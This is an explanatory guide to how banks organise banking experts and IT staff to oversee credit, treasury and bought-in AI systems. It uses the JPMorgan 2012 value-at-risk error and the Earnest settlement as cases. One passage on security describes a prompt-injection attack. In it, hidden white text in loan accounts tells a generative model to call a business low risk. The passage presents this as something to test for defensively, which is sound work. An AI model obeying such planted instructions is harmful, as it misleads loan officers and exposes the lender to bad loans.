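Most of the banks that MAS reviewed kept a formal inventory of their AI, partly to make sure that staff used each system only within its approved scope, including the purpose, country and other conditions for which the bank had developed and validated it. Those conditions should include the early-repayment fee, but an engineer filling in the inventory might not think to list it.

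### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

JPMorgan's large trading loss in 2012 involved an ordinary statistical model, not AI. The case is still relevant because one of the errors was tiny, and people with different kinds of knowledge could have caught it.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Part of its portfolio was in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The office measured its risk by value at risk, the loss it should not exceed on 95 out of 100 trading days. In January 2012 it switched to a new value-at-risk model, which cut the reported risk by about half while the traders were still adding to their positions. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion that year.

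JPMorgan Chase described its task force's report on the losses in a January 2013 filing. The task force found that staff ran the new model on spreadsheets and that one formula was wrong. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which always gives half the correct result. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the one-point change by the average, 2.5, gives 40%, while dividing it by the sum, 5, gives 20%.

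The task force could not say exactly how much the formula had lowered the reported risk. The losses came from the trades, but the error made the trades look safer than they were.

An engineer who had worked through a single rate by hand would have found the mistake. The bank's model reviewers noticed that the spreadsheet calculation was "error prone", yet the bank approved the model and never automated it. A market-risk manager should have been able to spot the problem without opening the spreadsheet, by asking why the risk had halved while the positions were growing.

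The bank employed people who could have asked this question, but some of the office's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office, according to the task force. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job. The office had also exceeded its risk limit that January, so it had a reason to welcome the lower figure.

### Earnest's student loans, 2025

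The student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that the Massachusetts Attorney General announced on 10 July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, contains the details. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted no breach of the law, and no court has tested the evidence.

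Earnest used a scorecard to assess applications to refinance student loans. People had chosen the variables and weights that they expected to predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. An applicant with a good income could therefore lose points because other students from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleges that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants.

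A specialist in fair-lending law could have recognised an applicant's college as a possible stand-in for race, and a data scientist could have measured how outcomes differed by race. According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. An ordinary accuracy test would not have helped much, because a college's default rate may well predict whether its students repay.

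The case also shows the risk of trusting lending experience too much. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model on approvals and prices, and Earnest had no written policy for such exceptions. An underwriter could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers lead to high incomes. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

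The Massachusetts Attorney General also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate underwriters' earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model can do very well on a held-out test because the test measures whether it agrees with the underwriters, not whether borrowers repay. A validator could have seen the problem by asking what the outcome field contained, without knowing anything about student loans.

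Two other alleged flaws were outside the scoring models. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before they submitted a full application. Testing the scoring model could not have revealed this rule, because a test covers only the applicants who reach the model. A compliance officer who followed an application from the first screen would have come across the rule.

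The other flaw concerned the reasons that American lenders have to give applicants they decline. When Earnest's employees declined someone manually, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational variables that could lower a score, and if the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. The menu would probably have passed a software test, since it saved a valid entry every time, but the employees who used it must have known that reasons were missing.

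Earnest had a policy that should have brought some of this knowledge together. The compliance officer was supposed to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but never received one.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. It must also stop using the cohort default rate and the rank of an applicant's school. Other American authorities may take a different view. Massachusetts brought its case under state consumer law, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority.

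### What banking experts miss

An experienced banker can read a hundred outputs and see nothing wrong with a system that is about to fail.

**Data leakage** means that a model had information in development that it will not have in use, which makes its test results better than its real performance will be. A banker can catch some of it, like the overwritten house values, but other forms are purely technical. For example, many small businesses borrow repeatedly. If a data scientist splits past loans at random, a garage's 2021 loan may be used to fit the model and its 2022 loan to test it. The test then partly measures how well the model performs on businesses it has already seen. An engineer can repeat the test with all of a customer's loans on the same side of the split. If the model caught 80% of defaults in the original test and catches 60% in the new one, the bank should expect it to catch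 60% among new customers. Security staff and MAS use "data leakage" to mean leaks of confidential information, so people using the term should check that they mean the same thing.

**Broken data feeds** can produce believable numbers. Suppose the exchange-rate feed to a treasury model freezes on a Friday and the model keeps using that rate for two weeks. If the bank holds £400 million in dollars and the dollar moves by 3%, the model will misstate the holding's value by £12 million. A treasurer who follows the currency closely might notice, but could also miss the error because Friday's rate looks normal. An engineer can set an alert for any rate more than an hour old during trading.

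**Unstable outputs** are hard to detect from a single response. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal* reports that ChatGPT was asked the same question on several occasions and gave different information, from different sources, each time. Some of that variation could reflect real changes in savings rates, but some of the rates it gave were out of date. An engineer can rule out changes in the facts by sending a system the same loan file 100 times. If 70 summaries describe the borrower's cash position as strong and 30 describe it as weak, a loan officer who reads only one can't tell that the system is inconsistent.

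Security holes may not be visible in the documents a banker reads. An applicant could add a line of white text on a white background to a set of accounts, telling the generative model to describe the business as low risk. The software extracts this line with the rest of the text, and the model may follow it. The loan officer would then see ordinary accounts and a favourable summary. A security engineer would test for this before launch by submitting files with hidden instructions, with the supplier's help if the bank bought the system.

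### Who is likely to catch what

The comparison below is a judgement based mostly on invented examples. The JPMorgan and Earnest cases show that such flaws occur in real firms, but both became public after something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often either group would catch a flaw in advance. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of how well reviewers find errors in live outputs.

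| Flaw | What a banking expert could notice | What the IT team could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Payment holidays hide defaults | The arrears clock stops | A surprisingly low default rate, if they split the results by holiday |
| A repossession value replaces the original | Nobody has this value on the day of the application | One field predicts default suspiciously well |
| A variable stands in for a protected trait | The link between the variable and the group | Unequal approval rates, if they can estimate each applicant's group |
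| An answer uses the wrong savings limit | The wrong figure | A mismatch with a list of current limits, if someone maintains one |
| The bank abolishes a fee | The change, on the day of the decision | Forecast errors, months later |
| The same customer is in both sets of data | Almost nothing | Repeated customer numbers |
| An exchange rate freezes | An outdated rate, if they follow the market | An old timestamp |
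| A summary varies from run to run | Nothing, from a single copy | Differences between repeated runs |
| A document contains hidden instructions | A summary that is too favourable for the accounts | The hidden text |

In several of these cases, the IT team can test a banking expert's suspicion at scale. The collections manager has to explain the arrears clock only once. A data scientist can then write a check that compares payment-holiday loans with the rest every time the bank refits the model, and consult the manager again if the gap looks wrong.

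## How to organise banking experts and IT staff

The data scientist who needs to know about the arrears clock often works in a different department from the collections manager who could explain it, and they have no reason to meet. FICO, which sells credit scores and decision software to banks, surveyed more than 250 bank technology executives with Corinium Global Intelligence in the second quarter of 2025. According to CIO Dive, almost three-quarters of the 125 chief analytics and AI officers in the survey said their organisation had too little collaboration between business and IT. Just over 5% of respondents reported strong alignment between AI projects and business goals.

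FICO benefits if executives think they need better systems for managing AI. It also questioned only people on the technology side, and underwriters or treasurers might have described the problem differently.

The finding is still plausible, because researchers with nothing to sell had heard similar complaints years earlier. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that built products with machine learning. Data scientists often struggled to understand the data and to reach anyone who could explain it. One team received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to build a model from. The interviews predate ChatGPT and covered many industries. Only two of the 45 people were domain experts, so the interviews mainly show what technical staff found difficult.

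### Four arrangements

Suppose a bank has four business units, each with enough work for two and a half technical specialists (data scientists or engineers). A specialist costs £100,000 a year and a banking expert £80,000. The bank could organise them in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who sets priorities | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI team | Head of AI | 10 specialists | £1.00 million |
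| Data scientists inside the units | Head of each unit | 12 specialists, because no unit can hire half a person | £1.20 million |
| Central team with lent experts | Head of AI, with the units | 10 specialists, and 4 experts for two days a week | £1.13 million |
| Joint product teams | Business owner of each system | 12 specialists and 4 full-time experts | £1.52 million |

The central team looks cheapest partly because the table leaves out the hours that banking experts spend answering its questions.

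**A central AI team** takes requests from the whole bank. The head of AI decides which to accept and how to build them, and the business unit decides whether to use the result. Experts share most of their knowledge through written requirements and occasional meetings, so they mainly answer questions the data scientists thought to ask. Few people would think to mention the arrears clock in a requirements document. The usual failure is a well-built system that rests on a misunderstanding. Early signs are unanswered emails to experts, basic questions about the data that come up only after testing, and tools that a unit accepts and then quietly stops using.

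A central team usually has no authority over the experts it depends on. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) reports a four-year study of such a team at a multinational fashion company. It compares two projects by the same developers, who got the knowledge they needed from experts in one but not the other. The developers did better when it was clear whose job a task was, when the task was central to that job, and when the experts all did it in much the same way.

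Two projects at one fashion company cannot establish the causes, but a bank can easily check whether the conditions hold. Mortgage underwriting probably meets all three, while payment holidays may meet none if branches, collections staff and product managers can all grant them, each for their own reasons and as a small part of their work. A central team that needs to understand payment holidays should therefore plan to interview several people and expect disagreement.

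**Data scientists inside business units** report to the head of the unit, who decides what they build. They overhear the loan officers' complaints and can ask about a strange figure at once. However, units duplicate some of each other's work, and each has too few data scientists for them to check one another's work properly. Nahar and colleagues describe an eight-person team whose only data scientist felt somewhat isolated.

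This arrangement tends to fail slowly. Suppose the mortgage unit counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days of arrears and the small-business unit counts it after 60. Each unit's model may work well, but the treasury cannot meaningfully add their forecasts together. Other signs of failure are models missing from the bank's inventory and a system that nobody dares to change after its builder has left.

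In **a central team with lent experts**, each unit lends the team a loan officer or payments specialist for, say, two days a week over six months. The head of AI still decides how the system is designed, and the unit decides what it is for. The expert can correct a misunderstanding within minutes, but has two managers and may not have the authority to speak for either. The unit should state in writing what the expert may agree to.

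Lending banking experts to the IT team fails when units send the person they can most easily spare, or call the expert back whenever work piles up. The expert then misses meetings or has to phone the unit to answer ordinary questions. A block of time at the start may work better than the same hours spread over six months. One data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed wanted a week or two with one person who knew the data, because without constant contact the team misread something and then built on the mistake.

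**A joint product team** brings together an underwriter, a data scientist and an engineer for as long as the system runs. The business owner decides what they work on. This arrangement costs the most, but the banking and technical staff learn from each other every day.

Research on hiring software gives some idea of what this contact can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (van den Broek, 2022) describes three years of fieldwork that followed a supplier of hiring software and its main client. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a related 2021 article by van den Broek and others, in which developers and human-resources staff repeatedly learned from each other and developed a new way of working that combined the model with the experts' judgement. The research was done before generative AI was common and concerns hiring rather than lending. But it suggests that a bank cannot get everything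 it needs from its experts in a single interview, because experts and developers may both change their minds as they see what the model does.

Contact also helps developers choose a useful product. VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI* describes another recruitment project, in which a complex matching algorithm failed because it did not fit the way recruiters worked, but a simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded.

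A joint team's weakness is that everyone in it wants the product to succeed. After a year, the underwriter may defend the model as keenly as the data scientist does. It is a warning sign if meeting minutes record no disagreements, or if the team accepts known problems in the week before a launch.

A bank can use different arrangements for different systems. The mortgage scorer, with £4 billion of lending a year, and the payments agent each justify a joint team. A central team can look after the meeting summariser. Smaller predictive models often suit a central team with experts lent by the units, provided these are people the units would rather keep.

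### What banks do

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025. All 13 used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), nine banks had fully integrated AI risk into their existing risk management function, one had a separate unit for all AI risks, and three had some other arrangement.

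Some larger banks had a central first-line team that supplied models to the rest of the bank. Some central teams also provided dashboards with standard measures, so business staff could follow a model's results without building their own reports. Some banks involved experts more directly by letting certain first- or second-line staff approve or veto a use of AI, or by asking the people who acted on a model's outputs to send corrections during testing.

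The banks disagreed on what a human in the loop has to do. For some, the term meant only that an employee could explain a credit decision if the customer asked. A bank could therefore report human involvement even if nobody had looked at the application before the decision.

*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the small group of banks it covers had set up AI policies or committees. It adds that oversight by the second and third lines may need further development, and it warns against applying the findings to the whole sector. The banks described their own practices, and the ECB notes that nobody has yet measured whether the new committees and units work, so the counts don't show which arrangements are best.

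Singapore's AI handbook of March 2026, produced by the 24-member MindForge consortium, came with case studies of the banks DBS and Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). DBS checks each proposed use of AI against legal, security and ethical requirements, and rates its materiality. It tracks all its models in a central repository, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant built in-house and released in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls.

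DBS combines central rules with groups drawn from several departments. A cross-functional taskforce evaluates pilots, and generative AI needs more senior approval, according to DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*. The bank's operations unit has also defined who does what for each use of generative AI, work that won a trade prize in WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025*. Banks' own accounts and trade prizes are better evidence of how a process should work than of how often it stops a bad system.

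An approval process can also be too demanding. Senior data and AI leaders from banks said at a private discussion, reported in DataIQ's *AI governance in banking*, that business teams are more likely to experiment on their own if they see approval as a barrier. Some banks now sort common uses into categories with standard approval paths, and keep the detailed assessment for systems that involve customer decisions, sensitive data or regulatory duties. They also add questions about AI to existing reviews, such as supplier and security checks. This reduces duplication, but the reviewers need to recognise when an answer about lending or payments makes no sense.

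### Closeness and independence

A loan officer who has worked with the data scientists for six months knows why the model ignores overdrafts and what happened when they tried to include them. But the officer helped make that decision, likes the colleagues who would have to redo the work, and is working to the same launch date, so may be reluctant to question it. An underwriter from another department has none of these ties, but might need a week to find a doubtful assumption, or miss it altogether.

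The three lines separate the people who work closely with an AI system from those who review it independently. The first line knows the system best because it builds it, uses it and answers for its results. The second line can object without putting a project of its own at risk, and internal audit can check whether anyone responded to the objections. Effective challenge requires expertise and standing as well as independence, so putting reviewers in a separate department is not enough.

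The arrangement is weakest where knowledge passes from the first line to the second. A validator who has never made a loan learns about lending from the developers' documents, which list only the assumptions the developers noticed. If nobody in the first line thought about payment holidays, the validator will probably miss them too.

A bank can reduce this problem by having banking experts in both product development and validation. One underwriter belongs to the product team. Another, who reports to a different manager and had no part in the design, helps the validator for perhaps ten days a year. If the second underwriter earns £80,000 for 220 working days, those ten days cost about £3,600 in salary.

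The validator should also join early, while changes are still easy to make. Attending design meetings and asking questions does little harm to independence, but choosing the variables or cut-offs does, because the validator would later have to judge those choices. The expert inside the product team risks staying too long, and should probably return to ordinary lending after a year or two. This keeps the expert's knowledge current and brings in someone new to the model.

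Banks also have to decide which department should coordinate these reviews. Participants at a Swiss industry roundtable considered a coordinating function critical and broadly saw compliance as suited to the role, though they wanted the business side involved (Swiss Fintech Innovations, 2025). Compliance has the independence to do it, but its staff may not know how a treasury forecasts cash.

Singapore's UOB has put more of the work in the first line. Its head of AI, interviewed in Oliver Wyman's *Why AI value delivery is banking's next competitive edge*, has experience in both retail and wholesale banking and is responsible for AI delivery, the bank's platforms and first-line governance. Someone with this background can spot a bad idea early. But the second line's check becomes more important when one person is responsible for both delivering systems and checking them first.

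Deloitte argues that leaving AI governance to either the first or the second line weakens coordination and leaves gaps in skills. Deloitte advises banks on AI, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but the ECB's workshops with 13 banks gave an example of what can go wrong. Most of the banks had assessed whether their systems complied with the EU AI Act, but they typically relied on the developers' assessments of their own work or on whether the bank's policies covered the Act's requirements, neither of which involves an independent check of the system itself.

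### Decision rights for one credit model

Even with the right people on each side, a bank needs to settle in advance who may decide what. IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, recommends removing any ambiguity about who can hold back a launch or return to an earlier version. For the model that scores the bakery's loan application, the decisions could look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they must consult or tell |
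|---|---|---|
| What the model is for, and where the cut-offs are | Head of small-business lending | A loan officer, the data scientist and the compliance officer |
| Which data and labels to use | The collections manager, for what they mean, and the engineer, for how they arrive | The data scientist and the validator |
| Whether the test results are good enough | The validator | An underwriter from outside the team and the data scientist |
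| Whether to stop the model | The head of small-business lending, the validator or the engineer on duty, each acting alone | Everyone else in this table, within an hour |
| Whether to restart it | The head of small-business lending and the validator together | The person who stopped it |
| Whether to change the model, its data or its use | The head of small-business lending, and the validator too if the change is material | Loan officers, the collections manager, the engineer and the compliance officer, before the change |

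The head of small-business lending can refuse to launch a model that passed its tests, but cannot launch one that failed them. If the bank needs an exception, someone more senior should grant it, with limits on the model's use and an end date.

The collections manager and the engineer both need to approve the data, because misunderstanding a field or missing a fault in its delivery could ruin the model. Of the two, only the manager can confirm that "no arrears" includes borrowers on a payment holiday, and only the engineer knows whether the field arrives empty on Mondays.

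Banking experts and IT staff have to tell each other about changes. The engineer tells the loan officers about a software update, and the head of small-business lending tells the engineer about a new policy on payment holidays. The law firm Linklaters, summarising the executive version of the MindForge handbook, lists change management among the handbook's recommendations, so that a firm can trace each change and review it appropriately. A bank can apply this to business policy as well as software.

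Several people can stop the model on their own because a needless stop usually costs less than a serious fault. Suppose the model normally handles 60 small-business loan applications a day without a loan officer. If the engineer stops it, loan officers have to assess those 60 by hand, which costs £2,025 a day at 45 minutes per application and £45 an hour.

Now suppose the field for existing debts may have gone blank. If it has, the model approves ten loans a day with a true default risk of 12%. A loan still earns £1,740 if the borrower repays and loses £20,000 if not, so each of the ten has an expected loss of 0.12 × £20,000 − 0.88 × £1,740, or about £870, for a total of about £8,700 a day. If loan officers would catch these cases, stopping the model is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 2,025 ÷ 8,700, or roughly 23%. An engineer who is only one-third sure should therefore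 stop it. Few engineers will do so if they expect a reprimand for a false alarm, so the bank should say in advance that it will not punish false alarms raised in good faith.

### The working routine

Decision rights matter most when something has gone wrong. In ordinary weeks, the banking experts and IT staff need a few shared documents and a regular meeting, perhaps half an hour a week for the bakery's model.

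Bankers can use their experience to write **shared test cases** that engineers can run. For example, a loan officer can copy the bakery's file and raise its existing debts from £10,000 to £60,000. The system should not give the copy a lower probability of default than the original. Comparing two scores is much easier than checking one alone, because nobody knows whether the correct probability for the original is 3% or 4%. In a third version the debt field is empty, and the system should send that file to a loan officer instead of treating the debt as zero.

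The test cases should cover the whole system. One file could include the £18,000 flood insurance payment, to check that the supplier's software does not count it as turnover and that the generated summary does not present it as growth in the bakery's business. At the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, model teams often thought their responsibility ended once the model was accurate, and some product teams had no plan for testing the finished product. The business owner should therefore name one person to run the test of the whole system.

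If each test case takes half an hour to write, the loan officers can write 40 in 20 hours, and the engineers can then rerun them after every update with little effort. Each case should record the expected result, the reason for it and the author. The validator should keep ten of the cases secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the system to pass the cases they know without fixing the underlying problem.

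**A common glossary** prevents people from agreeing to different things. Nahar and colleagues found that data scientists may use "performance" for the accuracy of predictions, while many software engineers associate it with response time. Banking adds more meanings:

| Word | To a banker | To technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether borrowers keep up their payments | Accuracy, or response time |
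| Default | A borrower's failure to repay | The value a program uses when nobody enters one |
| Recovery | Money collected after a borrower defaults | Getting a system running again after a failure |
| Validation | A critical check of a model and its limits | Tuning a model on separate data, or checking the format of an entry |

Confusion over the term in the second row could cause real damage. If an engineer writes that "missing debts are set to default", a loan officer may think that the system treats those applicants as bad risks, when it assumes that they owe nothing. The glossary should give each word one agreed meaning and use a different term, such as "fallback value", for any other meaning. It also needs the bank's own definitions, including how many days in arrears count as a default and whether the count pauses during a payment holiday.

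**A log of objections and answers** records what people questioned and what happened next. Each entry needs the objection, the evidence, a named person who must answer, the decision, and a date for checking whether the decision was right.

Suppose a loan officer objects that seaside cafés score too well when they apply in September, because their six months of bank statements cover only the busy season. The data scientist finds 400 such loans. The model predicted a default rate of 3%, or 12 loans, but 24 defaulted. Chance alone would typically move the count by three or four, so the objection looks right. The team decides to ask seasonal businesses for 12 months of statements, and the loan officer and the data scientist agree to review the results in a year.

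The log also helps outsiders judge whether the arrangement works. If a model has run for a year without any objections, it may be excellent, but more likely, people have stopped looking for problems or stopped recording them. A log full of objections answered only with "noted" is also a bad sign. Internal audit can pick ten entries and check whether anything changed as a result.

**A path for unresolved disputes** is necessary because some objections cost money or delay a launch. An employee who complains to the other person's manager may make things worse. Experts regarded this as unfair in earlier research cited by Narayanan and colleagues. Escalation is less personal if it happens automatically after a fixed time. For example, the loan officer and the data scientist could have five working days to agree. If they don't, the head of small-business lending and the head of validation have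 another five. If the dispute is still unresolved, it goes to the bank's risk committee, which must decide at its next meeting and record any dissent.

The bank also has to specify what happens until the committee meets. A new system should wait, but if the system is already running, the bank can often take the disputed cases out of the automatic process. For example, if the model scores 400 seasonal businesses a year, or about eight a week, loan officers could review them all in six hours a week at 45 minutes each. That workload is small enough to sustain until the meeting, and manual review removes the incentive to win the argument by stalling.

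### Whether AI itself narrows the gap

Generative AI could make some of this coordination easier. A data scientist can ask a model how lenders usually treat payment holidays, and a loan officer can ask for a plain explanation of a test result. The best evidence comes from outside finance. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, run between May and July 2024.

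The employees worked in research and development (R&D) or in commercial jobs such as marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one R&D employee and one commercial employee, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each person or pair spent a one-day online workshop developing a proposal for a real business need. Expert evaluators rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

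| Group | Quality compared with people working alone without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those from people working alone without AI. For people with AI, adding a colleague made little difference to average quality. But about 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of people working alone without AI.

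AI also reduced the difference between the two professions' proposals. Among staff working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs working without AI made proposals that were mostly either technical or commercial, perhaps because one partner dominated. More of the proposals from pairs with AI fell in between.

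Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and several of the company's employees co-wrote the paper. The tool is also several generations old, so a current model might narrow the divide further. More importantly for a bank, the employees in the study were developing ideas, which can be good in many ways, rather than looking for an error that somebody else had missed. A balanced proposal for a new credit model may still rest on the wrong definition of default, and a general-purpose model cannot determine when a particular bank stops counting days in arrears unless someone has given it that information.

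A bank asks both an underwriter and a validator to review a model because they notice different things. If both use the same AI system to draft their comments, they may produce similar lists and miss the same flaw. They can reduce this risk by writing down their own objections before using AI to look for more.

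## How to oversee AI bought from outside suppliers

A bank that builds its own scoring model employs both the data scientist who understands the model and the collections manager who understands the task. When it buys one, the people who understand the model work for the supplier. The bank's IT team can see what goes into the software and what comes out, but often can't find out why the software produced a particular result.

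A bank remains accountable for AI it buys from outside suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's final guidelines hold firms accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore* interprets the earlier draft the same way and notes that it made no exception for open-source models. A bank that downloads an open-source model may have no supplier to help when something goes wrong.

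### What supervisors found and what they expect

In its review of large Australian firms, APRA found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. Contracts often had not kept up with how firms used AI, and APRA saw little evidence of terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notices or changes in data handling. Few firms had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier.

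APRA gives no counts, so "few" is hard to interpret. But these firms were among the country's largest buyers, and smaller firms, which have less bargaining power, are unlikely to have better contracts. APRA now expects firms to secure enough transparency to follow a system's behaviour, material changes and problems for as long as they use it. A board could start by asking to see ten of the bank's own files that the software got wrong. It would learn more from them than from a slide showing the supplier's average accuracy.

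The American agencies accept that a bank may never see a supplier's code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve's guidance still applies the same principles to bought models, data and parameter values. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank has the model customised, it should document and justify the adjustments and evaluate them as part of validation. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the supplier withholds.

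MAS's draft mentioned "compensatory testing", meaning tests that a firm runs itself to make up for what a supplier does not disclose. ASIFMA asked MAS to define when a disclosure is inadequate and to limit the rules to AI that a firm buys directly. It also argued that suppliers should remain accountable for the parts they control. CNA's summary of the final text suggests that MAS kept firms accountable for more than the AI they buy directly. A bank can still recover money from a supplier under their contract, but it remains responsible to its supervisor.

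### Before purchase: test the bank's own files

Suppose the bakery's bank wants new software to extract turnover, profit and existing debts from loan applicants' documents. A supplier offers a product that was 97% accurate in the supplier's own tests. The supplier may have reported that figure honestly, but it depends on which documents the supplier chose and what it counted as a correct answer.

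The bank can run its own test in five steps:

1. **Loan officers choose 200 past files.** About 120 are ordinary and 80 are hard exceptions, such as accounts that cover 15 months, two businesses that share a bank account, or an insurance payment that looks like turnover. They include declined applications, because the software will have to process those too.
2. **They write down the correct answers before anyone runs the software.** Otherwise they may accept a plausible wrong figure. A second officer answers 40 of the cases independently. If the two disagree on several, the bank has to settle its own rules first.
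3. **The head of small-business lending and the validator set the pass marks.** They set one for each loan type as well as one for the total, and they do it before they see any results.
4. **The IT team runs the cases.** The engineers remove names and account numbers, and use a test environment in which the supplier cannot keep the files. The supplier may see 50 of the cases to set up its product, but not the other 150.
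5. **Loan officers and engineers go through the errors together.** An engineer can recognise a page that failed to load, while a loan officer can tell whether an error would have changed the lending decision.

At half an hour per file, and 20 minutes for each second answer, the loan officers need about 113 hours. At £45 an hour, that costs £5,100.

Each important loan type needs at least ten test cases. If the software gets one in five farm loans wrong, a test with ten farm loans will show no errors about 11% of the time, compared with about half the time for a test with three.

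A bought credit score needs a larger test. The bank can run several thousand past applications through the model and compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. It should use loans made after the supplier finished collecting its data, because the supplier may have developed the score using credit bureau records that include the bank's older loans.

### In the contract: terms that keep the tests useful

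The test results apply only to the version the bank tested, so the contract has to let the bank repeat the test and, if the results get worse, end the contract. The periods below are examples.

| Term | What the bank should secure | Who in the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its standing instructions or its filters, with both versions available meanwhile | Engineers and loan officers, to rerun the cases |
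| Test results | The supplier's results for each version, split by document type and customer group | The validator |
| Incidents | A report within two days of an outage, a data leak or a known type of wrong output, including one found at another customer | The engineer on duty and the business owner |
| Audit | The right to inspect the supplier's controls, or to send an independent auditor | Internal audit |
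| Data | No training on the bank's files without consent, and notice of new subcontractors | Security and compliance staff |
| Exit | The bank's records in a usable format, and six months' continued service after either side ends the contract | The business owner and the IT team |

A banking expert should read the contract's incident clause before the lawyers finish it. Ordinary software contracts usually define an incident as an outage or a security breach. AI software can run without either and still put the wrong debts in a thousand loan files, and the supplier would not have to report that under the usual definition.

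Notice of changes may be the hardest contract term to get. ASIFMA told MAS that suppliers often change AI products without telling their customers. Fintech News Singapore, writing about the MindForge handbook, says most suppliers will accept a notice clause if asked, but offers no evidence. A supplier that updates its product every week cannot give 30 days' notice each time. It could instead let the bank stay on a fixed version and move to a new one every quarter. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with same-day notice.

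Exit terms are of little use until the bank has tested them. Suppose the software processes 100 files a day and an employee needs 20 minutes to enter one by hand. Without the software, the bank would need 33 hours of work a day, or about five people. It could probably manage this for a week, but not for the three months it might take to install a replacement. Once a year, the bank could enter files by hand for a day and run the 200 cases through a competitor's product. This would show the bank how long it could cope and whether the competitor's product was worth switching to.

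### What a supplier can reasonably keep secret

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some information. Competitors could copy a model's design, attackers could use a detailed description of its defences, and the training data may belong to other customers. Fintech News Singapore reports that suppliers tend to decline requests for details of the training data, partly because they consider it commercially sensitive, and that most financial firms have no documented process for deciding whether to insist.

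A bank can oversee AI it buys without seeing all the technical details, such as the source code. A loan officer could find out whether the software handles farm accounts correctly by testing it on ten farm files, but not by reading the code. But the bank needs to know the product's intended use and known limits, the countries and years its data came from, which other companies' models it runs on, and what happens to customers' documents. The supplier can disclose all of this without enabling a competitor to rebuild the product.

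A bank that buys credit scores also needs the supplier to reveal which factors lowered each applicant's score. Without this information, an American lender cannot give declined applicants the required reasons. The supplier can keep the exact weights secret, but the bank should not use the score to decline anyone if the supplier refuses to provide reliable reasons for each applicant.

The handbook offers three substitutes for missing information, and they are not equally useful. The bank's own tests show how the software behaves on its files, but not how the supplier protects data. An independent auditor can check the supplier's controls without revealing them to the bank, but a security certificate doesn't show whether the debt figures are correct. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses, can make a supplier more careful, but it pays only after the damage, and money may not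 bring back a customer whom the bank wrongly turned down. Before it faces a salesperson's deadline, the bank should decide which substitutes it will accept for each missing item and who may approve a purchase without them.

### After an update: 188 right, then 190

The bank buys the software, which gets 188 of the 200 cases right. Six months later, the supplier announces an update. The engineers rerun the cases, and the new version gets 190 right.

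| Loan type | Cases | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm loans | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| All other loans | 190 | 178 | 186 |
| Total | 200 | 188 | 190 |

The update fixed eight cases, most of them badly scanned accounts, and broke six. A fixed scan and a broken farm loan case count equally, so the total rose by two. Anyone who saw only the improvement from 94% to 95% would approve the update.

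All six failures come from how the new version classifies merchant credit. Farmers often buy feed and fertiliser on credit from a merchant and pay after the harvest. This bank treats such credit as debt if it runs for more than 90 days. The new version treats it as an ordinary unpaid bill and leaves it out of existing debts, so a dairy farm that owes its feed merchant £45,000 appears to owe nothing. Many accountants would also treat it as an unpaid bill, and the supplier might even count the change as an improvement in its own tests because it does not know the bank's rule.

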